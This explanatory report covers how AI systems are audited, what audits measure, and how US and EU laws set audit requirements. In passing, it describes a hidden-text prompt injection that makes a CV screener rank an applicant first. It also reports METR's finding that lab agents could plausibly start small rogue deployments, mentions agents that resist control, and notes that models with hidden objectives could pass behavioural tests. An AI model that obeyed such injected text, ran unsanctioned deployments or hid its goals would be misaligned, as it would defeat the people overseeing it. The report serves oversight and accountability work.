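# Auditing AI systems: what audits measure, and how far developers' own risk reports can be trusted

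## What an AI audit is, and how it differs from a test or a disclosure

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports the result. The idea comes from older fields. Accountants audit companies' books, safety auditors inspect factories and airlines, and social scientists have long run "audit studies", sending employers near-identical job applications under different names and counting the callbacks each name gets. AI auditors have applied the idea to programs that rank job applicants, score defendants or place advertisements, and more recently to general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude and the companies that build them.

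People often use "audit", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, Bogen found in *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey of the field for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington. In a talk a few months later, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen argued that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", work that looks rigorous but ignores the real risks.

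### The parts of an audit

Definitions of an AI audit overlap enough to build on. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses one from a software standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers: "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to criteria such as regulations, standards and plans. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone to account. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) specifies that the results are reported to the organization being audited, the public, or another party such as a regulator or a court.

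Put together, these give an audit five parts: an object, criteria, evidence, a finding, and someone who has to answer for it.

For example, an auditor might examine a program that a retailer uses to screen CVs (the figures here are invented). The object is one version of the program, as the retailer used it for shop-floor jobs last year. The criterion is the rule, threshold or claim that the auditor compares the evidence with. Here it could be the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The evidence is the retailer's log of applications, in which the program forwarded 30% of the men and 21% of the women to a recruiter. Dividing 21 by 30 gives an impact ratio of 0.70. The finding is that the program falls short of the rule, so the retailer has to explain itself or change something.

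An audit needs a criterion, because otherwise no one can judge whether a result of 0.70 is acceptable. Auditors also have to specify which system they examined, or the vendor can reply that they looked at an old version. Birhane and colleagues applied this second requirement strictly when they collected academic audits. They excluded papers that studied fairness in the abstract and papers that tested a hypothetical model the researchers had trained themselves, because neither kind examined a real deployment.

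The same CV program could be examined in other ways. An evaluation is a test that measures what a model or system does. Working out the two selection rates is an evaluation, and the audit uses it as one piece of evidence. In a red-team exercise, people try to make the system misbehave, for example by hiding a line of white text in a CV that tells the program to rank it first. If the trick works, the retailer has learned of a weakness, but not how often real applicants exploit it. Bogen points out that red-teaming for unforeseen harms takes a broad mix of testers who are free to try what they like, while red-teaming a particular safeguard may call for specialists and a fixed protocol.

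An impact assessment is done before launch to identify whom the program could help or hurt, such as applicants with employment gaps or people with qualifications from abroad. It is partly a forecast, and there may be no log to compare it with yet. Verification is narrower than any of these and checks whether one specific claim is true, such as the vendor's statement that the program never receives applicants' names.

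A self-report is any description of a system's risks or safeguards by its developer. AI developers publish several kinds: a model card (a short statement of a model's uses, performance and limitations), a system card (a longer document, released with a model, on its tests, risks and safeguards), a safety framework (a policy on which capabilities require which safeguards) and a risk report (a periodic argument, with evidence, about how much risk the developer's models pose). All of these are disclosures. They can be detailed and candid, but the developer chose the questions, ran or commissioned the tests and wrote the conclusion. An auditor treats a self-report as either evidence to weigh or a claim to check.

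Researchers still disagree about how much an assessment must include to count as an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, uses "assessment" for evaluation, verification or both, and reserves "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work with "deep, secure access to non-public information". A newspaper that tests a sentencing tool with public records has done an audit by Birhane and colleagues' definition, but not by this one. The broader definition suits systems whose decisions leave evidence outside the company, such as hiring and sentencing tools. It suits a developer's claims about its internal safeguards much less well, because an outsider with public data has almost nothing to check them against.

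### First, second and third parties

Auditors also differ in how closely they are tied to the company they audit. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) sets out the usual three types in its glossary. In a first-party audit, a company assesses its own products or practices. A second-party auditor is an outsider under contract to the company. A third-party auditor has no contract with the company.

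First-party auditors work for the same company as the engineers, so they see the most and can get things fixed. The public rarely learns what they found. Costanza-Chock and colleagues cite an exception, in which an internal review at Amazon found that an experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women. The algorithm became news in 2018, after the company had dropped it.

Second-party auditors bring outside expertise and can often see code and documents, but audits of two vendors of candidate-screening software, pymetrics and HireVue, drew criticism. Academic contractors examined pymetrics' code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their method and results. Many researchers still objected, in an open letter, when pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", because the company had funded it and several employees had co-authored the paper. HireVue hired the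 consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of keeping the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

Third-party auditors choose their own targets and decide what to publish. In 2016, for example, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica showed that a commercial score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Because they are independent, third-party auditors usually have less evidence to work with. They tend to have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs, and seldom have white-box access, which would let them inspect the model's internals.

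The contract test gives odd results in some cases. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", which would include the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire. Raji and colleagues use "internal" for employees only. Groves and colleagues concede that the line between second and third party may not be clear in practice. A test based on interest is more useful. Under this test, a third party is an assessor who neither built nor uses the system and has no stake in the result. An auditor can sign an access agreement without gaining a stake, but one who hopes for next year's contract has one.

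### Two traditions

Audits of decision systems and online platforms developed outside the companies that run them. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) describes an early example, Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of Google's advertising service. Sweeney examined the ads that appeared on searches for 2,184 racially associated names. Ads suggesting an arrest record were far more likely to appear for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. She could not determine why. Someone might have targeted the ads that way, or the system might have learned from users who clicked on them more often after searching for Black-sounding names. Outside audits often establish what a system does without determining which of several explanations is correct.

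*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of error rates in commercial face analysis, helped the method spread quickly. Birhane and colleagues counted 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 in computing and related venues alone. They found that only some audits led to the accountability their authors wanted, such as a product recall, a redesign or a new rule.

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, had a different complaint, which was that outside audits usually come after launch, when the system has already hurt someone. They proposed an internal procedure that runs during development and can end in a decision not to launch. It is called SMACTR, after its five stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrated it with an imaginary consultancy that has one client who wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth and another who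 wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

Auditors begin with scoping, when they have as little contact with the system as possible. The product team supplies its requirements document and the principles it claims to follow, and the auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. In the mapping stage, they record who built what, interview the engineers, and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a technique from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail so that the worst can be tackled first. A false alarm from the abuse tool could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The smile detector may shut out autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common, even though it looks harmless by comparison.

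During artifact collection, the auditors work through a checklist of expected documents, including model cards and datasheets (descriptions of how a dataset was made and what it contains), and can make the product team write any that are missing. They can already see a warning sign in the smile detector's datasheet, which shows that 77.8% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under. In the testing stage, they try inputs designed to provoke the failures on the list and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers, and write a summary report, supported by a file of all the documents so far. The smile detector might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, while the abuse tool might stall or the consultancy might cancel it.

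The procedure is strong on evidence but weaker on criteria. Auditors judge a system against the company's own list of principles, and Raji and colleagues leave others to decide how close to equal its performance across groups must be. They also acknowledge that the auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit". A more recent framework, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), offers outside assessors comparable tools: a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each role, a rubric for grading both the development process and its outcomes, and a report template.

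Costanza-Chock and colleagues reviewed this first tradition in 2022. Their field scan listed 438 individuals at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to AI audits. They interviewed 10 leading figures and surveyed all the organisations, receiving 152 responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. Of these, 12 had worked as first parties, 16 as second parties and 11 as third parties, and respondents could choose more than one role. The sample may not represent the field, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that few people were doing audits compared with the number discussing them. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told them that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point."

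By then, a second tradition was about to start around general-purpose models. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC) test early versions for dangerous abilities. ARC's evaluation team, which later became the independent nonprofit METR, ran similar pilots with Anthropic's Claude. People began to describe METR as an auditor, but METR objected in a 2024 note, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude."

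METR's reasons closely match the parts of an audit. The object was wrong because ARC never had the final GPT-4, which had a longer context window and solved problems better than the versions it tested. The evidence was thin, since ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) to see what it was capable of. The findings had no outside audience, as all the work fell under non-disclosure agreements and METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one formally expected the results to affect the decision to release, either. These were useful experiments in how to test a model, but anyone who took them for an audit would have wrongly believed that an outsider had cleared GPT-4 for release.

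Government institutes in Britain and the United States have since tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Even so, Brundage and colleagues concluded that at the end of 2025 frontier AI auditing, as they define it, "does not yet exist". Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer, tested models at a single moment, and seldom looked at how the company made decisions. The closest exception was METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels, which are stated grades of the confidence that an audit's evidence can support. Three of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, so this assessment is not fully independent, though the grade is modest.

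### Demand ahead of standards

Demand for audits has grown much faster than agreement on how to do them. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of American plans by the Center for Democracy and Technology, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. These plans have little in common beyond calling for an outside assessor. According to the same group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, some call for audits of particular uses, while others call for licensed private verifiers, a single testing body, or evaluators who work inside the companies. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that three states have already laid the foundation for audits of frontier models.

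The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, calls the third-party ecosystem "relatively nascent" and says that few organisations do such assessments. The 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how to apply these in practice. There is also disagreement about who counts as independent. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. METR, one of the groups criticised, replies that it takes no money from frontier labs. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) notes that no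 standard yet defines what a rigorous audit entails.

Under a voluntary accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' own minimum standards for their safety controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

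## Deciding what to audit: the model, the product or the company

The companies that signed the White House accord have to agree with their auditors on what to examine. An auditor can look at a model, a product built on it, or the company behind both, and an audit at one of these levels can miss a risk that is obvious at another.

A model is one saved version, or "checkpoint", of a trained network. An auditor who tests it directly can learn what it can do, such as whether it can write working attack code, and how it compares with the previous version. But customers rarely use a model on its own. They use a product that adds standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools the model can call, memory and monitoring. With good filters, a worrying model may do little harm, but one that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm once someone connects it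 to other software and gives it a long task.

For a hiring tool, the product is usually the right thing to audit, because a retailer can change the impact ratio by raising the score an applicant needs, without changing the model. But a product audit cannot show whether the developer runs a more capable model internally, whether a thief could copy the model's weights, or who can overrule the safety team, so answering those questions requires an audit of the company.

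Company-level audits have a weakness too, because good procedures do not prove that any particular model is safe. For this reason, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework, as the developer applies it, is good enough to control the risks. The two can reach different results because a company can fully follow a weak framework.

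### How a correct result can mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. This is to avoid what they call the abstraction error, in which an auditor mistakes a correct result about one part for a result about the whole. They describe four ways to make this error.

An auditor who examines only a developer's best-known product may miss a riskier system elsewhere. Developers have research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for single customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than any public product. The audited product may also change after the audit. If the developer adds a tool, loosens a filter or sends some users to a different model, the findings may no longer hold, even though the audited checkpoint is the same.

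A system can also be unsafe even when each of its components is safe. And a company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems and stored weights exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen. The rest of their argument is based on how developers work, rather than on a count of audits that went wrong.

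Brundage and colleagues ask lead auditors to combine evidence on models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware is the least obvious of these, but auditors can use records of which teams used which chips to find a large training run or an internal deployment that nobody announced. If a company cannot account for its chips, it may not fully understand its own activities, or it may be hiding something. Governance evidence, such as who wrote a document and what incentives they had, helps an auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. Brundage and colleagues still think audits of single components can be useful, as long as the auditor explains how the component relates to the whole.

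### Which harms to look for

Brundage and colleagues also propose four categories of risk. Intentional misuse covers people who use AI to do harm, such as fraudsters, hackers or someone trying to make a biological weapon. Unintended behaviour covers systems that act in ways their developers and users did not want, such as an agent that permanently deletes critical files or one that resists human control. Information security covers stolen model weights, leaked customer data and sabotage. Emergent social phenomena covers harms that arise from people's interactions with AI but fit neither misuse nor malfunction, such as emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis and encouragement of self-harm.

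They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little damage, such as invented citations in a textbook. This is a reasonable check for everyday harms but a weak one for catastrophes, because they have seldom or never happened. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, including the loss of skills as people rely on machines to think for them.

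The category of risk affects what to audit. A tester working from outside can learn a good deal about misuse of a chat product, but cannot judge how well the model's weights are protected. Emotional dependence develops over months of use, so a test of the model before release would probably miss it. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' own policies fully cover information security but only partly cover the other three categories, so the policies are an incomplete guide to what to audit. Laws draw the boundaries differently from company policies.

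### Turning a vague claim into one that can fail

Once the auditor and the company have agreed on what to audit and which harm to assess, they need a claim that evidence could prove wrong. Public claims often don't meet this standard. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* tried to validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released with them. Only 21% were directly verifiable, and ambiguous wording was one of the main obstacles. The study is a small proof of concept with its own scoring rubric, so the exact percentage matters less than the reasons claims failed.

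In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) says that a checkable claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would show whether the claim is true and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a named policy, which requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. This narrower claim leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch.

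The claim "our safeguards are effective" needs the same treatment, starting with what the safeguards are for. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests rewriting the developer's usage policy as a requirement. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, which puts the duty on the developer rather than on users. AISI also wants developers to say which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming.

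The next step is to fix the object, which here could be the consumer version of a chat assistant with the filters that ordinary customers get. Then comes the population, meaning the people or requests that the claim covers, followed by a threshold, a time window and the evidence. With invented details, the result might be:

> From 1 March to 31 May 2027, the consumer version of the assistant gave usable help with no more than 1% of 2,000 cyberattack requests. Outside testers with no inside knowledge of the filters wrote the requests and reran them weekly.

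The evidence would be the testers' log of each run and the developer's record of changes to the product. More than 20 usable answers in any week would make the claim false.

If the log for one week is missing and the logs for all the other weeks are fine, Zhao's method gives the verdict "undecidable" rather than "supported" or "contradicted". When the same records fit both a history in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, no sound rule can choose between them. A single clear violation is enough to contradict a claim about every case, but supporting such a claim requires evidence that no violation went unrecorded. The audited party's own log cannot supply that evidence, even if it is digitally signed, because a signature protects only the entries that someone wrote down. Zhao proves this for a simplified model of record-keeping, but has not tried the method on a real audit.

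The 1% threshold also needs a justification. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Effort may be a better measure. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), AISI and its collaborators imagine a developer that pays testers to find out how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer enters the result into a model of how far such obstacles would deter real attackers, then compares the estimated risk with a limit. The reason for the extra step, according to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, is that a threshold tied to a level of risk lets a developer base decisions about release and access on the test results.

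People keep finding new ways around safeguards, so the hypothetical developer keeps measuring after release and allows itself a month to respond before the risk crosses the limit. The month is an arbitrary placeholder, and a real developer would have to show how quickly it can act.

The finished claim is much weaker than the slogan because it does not cover expert attackers, other products or the versions that staff use. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require this kind of narrowing in its papers. Authors would have to list each safety claim with its scope and the materials needed to evaluate it. If they could not show reviewers those materials even in confidence, the claim could stay as background but could not support a conclusion that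 a model is below a danger threshold.

Careful wording does not make every claim testable. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) separates claims about bounded capabilities, which behavioural tests handle well, from claims that a hidden property is absent. "This model has no hidden objectives" is a claim of the second kind, and behavioural tests cannot verify it because a model with hidden objectives might behave well throughout the test. The paper proposes adding evidence from the model's internals for such claims.

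Claims about a company also need to be turned into something a reviewer can check. Homewood and colleagues use the example of a commitment to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after a model's release. A reviewer could grade the company directly on that commitment, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. The company could instead turn the commitment into specific controls, such as two named people who monitor the safety case and a quarterly review of threats, and the reviewer could test a random selection. A third option is to grade each process on a five-level maturity scale. Controls and maturity scales make it clearer what the company should fix, but they cost more, and rigid controls can slow its response to new risks.

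### What outsiders are there to do

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. For the chat assistant, the assessor could rerun the 2,000 requests, review whether they resemble what attackers would send, or check the argument that the results justify release. Rerunning the tests can expose coding errors and scores that shift with small changes in wording. Reviewing the method on paper cannot catch mistakes made while running the test, and reviewing the argument relies on documents that may describe the intended design rather than the working system.

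In a robustness assessment, outsiders test the same safety claim with their own methods, such as writing new requests or looking for a different kind of failure. Agreement between independent methods is stronger evidence than getting the same result again with one method. However, outsiders' methods vary in quality, and few people know both the testing techniques and the subject matter.

Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or labour, as when a biologist helps design a test of biological knowledge. This can improve the test considerably, but it is not an audit, because the biologist is not judging a claim. If the biologist later reviewed the same test, they would be checking their own work.

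The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, while models near or past one might also benefit from robustness work. But the estimate of how close a model is usually comes from the developer's own tests. All three functions also deal mainly with models and their safeguards, so an assessor could perform all three well and still make the abstraction error. The Forum, which represents the developers, expressly leaves broader auditing practices out of its report.

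### One risk across four companies

Widening the scope can leave auditors too little time to test anything well. Suppose six auditors have four weeks to check 40 commitments in a safety framework. That gives them 120 working days, or three per commitment. In three days an auditor can read some documents and interview someone, but can seldom rerun a serious test. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review based only on organisation charts, board minutes and public statements offers limited assurance and may produce recommendations too generic to help. Logs, staff interviews and tests of live systems give better evidence, but they cost more, take more staff time and carry more security risk. The upper assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would take years.

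METR dealt with this by assessing whole companies for only one risk. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents operating on its own without the company's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with public information and its own tests, which included eight open-ended challenges, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

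METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report METR wrote. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before allowing METR to disclose its information. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

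An audit of one model at its release could not have answered this question, because companies use models internally before releasing them, and the risk depends on what the agents can reach and who is watching them. METR considers periodic company assessments much more promising for this kind of risk than checks at public launch, and tentatively planned another for late 2026. But rogue deployment is only one part of the "unintended behaviour" category. Reading the report as a verdict on how the four companies handle bioweapons misuse or emotional dependence would repeat the abstraction error, this time about risks instead of systems.

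A separate METR project shows why the choice of population needs the same care. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI tools. Depending on the question, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR found most respondents through GitHub, academic directories, its own networks and X, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. It recommends running a similar survey inside the major AI companies, because this one did not sample their staff and cannot show how much AI speeds up their research.

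## Laws and standards an audit can check against

An auditor and a company can agree on their own criterion, but the company cannot negotiate down one set by a law or a published standard. Several such laws and standards have appeared since 2022, and their requirements differ widely. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California has set rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. In the EU, officials can inspect a model themselves. Most of these laws and standards require a company to have a process, often one it designs itself, and the auditor checks that process. Hardly any specify how a model must behave.

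| Source | Who faces the audit | Who does it | How often | Against what | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | A third party that the developer hires | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | The state and the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
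| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to have one | Registered auditors, from 2029 | No schedule | State law | The auditee | The auditor can lose its registration |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | When the AI Office decides | The Act's obligations, or risks to the EU as a whole | The Commission; Article 92 contains no duty to publish | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
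| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | An outside firm that the platform hires | At least yearly | The Act's duties and any codes of conduct the platform has joined | Regulators and the public, with redactions | Up to 6% of global turnover |
| White House accord | Six companies | An external auditor that each company hires | Hiring by 31 December 2026; no finishing date | Not stated in the published deadlines | Not stated in the published deadlines | None |
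| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that applies | A certification body | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | Requirements for a management system | The organisation; others see the certificate | Loss of the certificate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that adopts it | The organisation, or an assessor it hires | No schedule | The framework's suggested outcomes | Whoever the organisation chooses | None |

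### Illinois: a yearly audit of the company's own framework

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but Illinois is the first state to also require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The audit applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The risks in question are catastrophic, meaning that a model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help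 with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes biased hiring and emotional dependence, however many people they affect.

From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The company sets the thresholds itself. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains these duties, so the audit is mainly what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review.

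Suppose a framework commits the company to delaying a release if a model helps novices complete 60% (an invented figure) of a set of weapons-related tasks. The auditor can check whether staff ran the test and acted on the score. The Act does not require the auditor to consider whether the threshold should have been lower, such as 20%.

The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how far the company has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor who checks the whole section therefore has grounds to compare a developer's published risk claims with the evidence behind them. This could be the most useful part of the audit for anyone who relies on self-reports, although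 the Act does not specify how thorough the comparison has to be. The auditor does not have to check whether the company reported serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in section 15.

The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, apart from a fee that does not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and writes a signed report covering any material deviations, the audit method, and the auditors' conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can remove trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials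 can request access to the report, but the developer may keep its redactions in the version they see.

If a company skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to retain an auditor annually from 2028, but it sets no deadline for the first finished report.

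### California: rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, as Fox-Sowell reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The first, SB 813, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

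The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, or undergo any audit, to operate in California. The law offers a mild incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to one of the state's identified standards is relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to publish two levels of standards, one for meeting the state's legal requirements and another for systems that substantially exceeded them. Legislators dropped both. The agency will still write criteria for auditors, but the law does not require anyone to write those standards for the systems they examine.

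The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the term covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A research group that measures how well a model can hack would apparently not have to register.

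Registered auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no such ban. Accountants licensed in California can meet the independence rules by following their own professional standards instead.

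The auditor must list in its report anything within scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. These disclosures would help readers avoid the abstraction error, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the auditee. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

Bogen told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits, and that safety audits work best against defined expectations. California has yet to define those expectations, and Illinois can start requiring audits a year before California's registry has to open. In the meantime, developers may hire auditors whom no state has vetted. Virginia may license auditors too. Its legislators told a state commission to study the idea, and the Transparency Coalition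 expects a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

### The White House accord and federal law

The federal government has chosen voluntary pledges over binding rules. When the White House unveiled its accord with industry on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord contained four commitments but set no dates for them.

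The dates came from a meeting between the six companies and the administration's AI task force in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, according to Stan, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing. One who starts work on 1 January may have to use the company's existing safety framework as the criterion until the new standards are in place.

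The six companies can choose their own auditors, and the published deadlines don't include any qualifications an auditor must have. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. Established auditors would benefit commercially from such rules, but the worry is reasonable, because a company that only needs to have hired someone by a certain date has little reason to pay for a slow, thorough audit.

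Congress could replace the state laws with a national one, and some politicians have tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. On 10 September 2026 MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled and expected other states to follow California in 2027.

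Newsom and OpenAI have both called for national rules, and the Illinois Act allows for them. A developer can satisfy the Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rule must require independent audits and set incident-reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's. The accord would probably not qualify, because it is a set of voluntary pledges.

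### Inspections under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets officials examine a model themselves, so they don't have to rely on an auditor the developer pays. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

Officials can start by requesting documents and information, and can fine a company just for refusing. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may then evaluate the model to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations, if the information gathered is insufficient, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can hold a "structured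 dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards before demanding access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at any level that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the inspectors do. Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that a company could otherwise watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour.

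If the Commission then considers a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In an emergency it can act before opening formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market.

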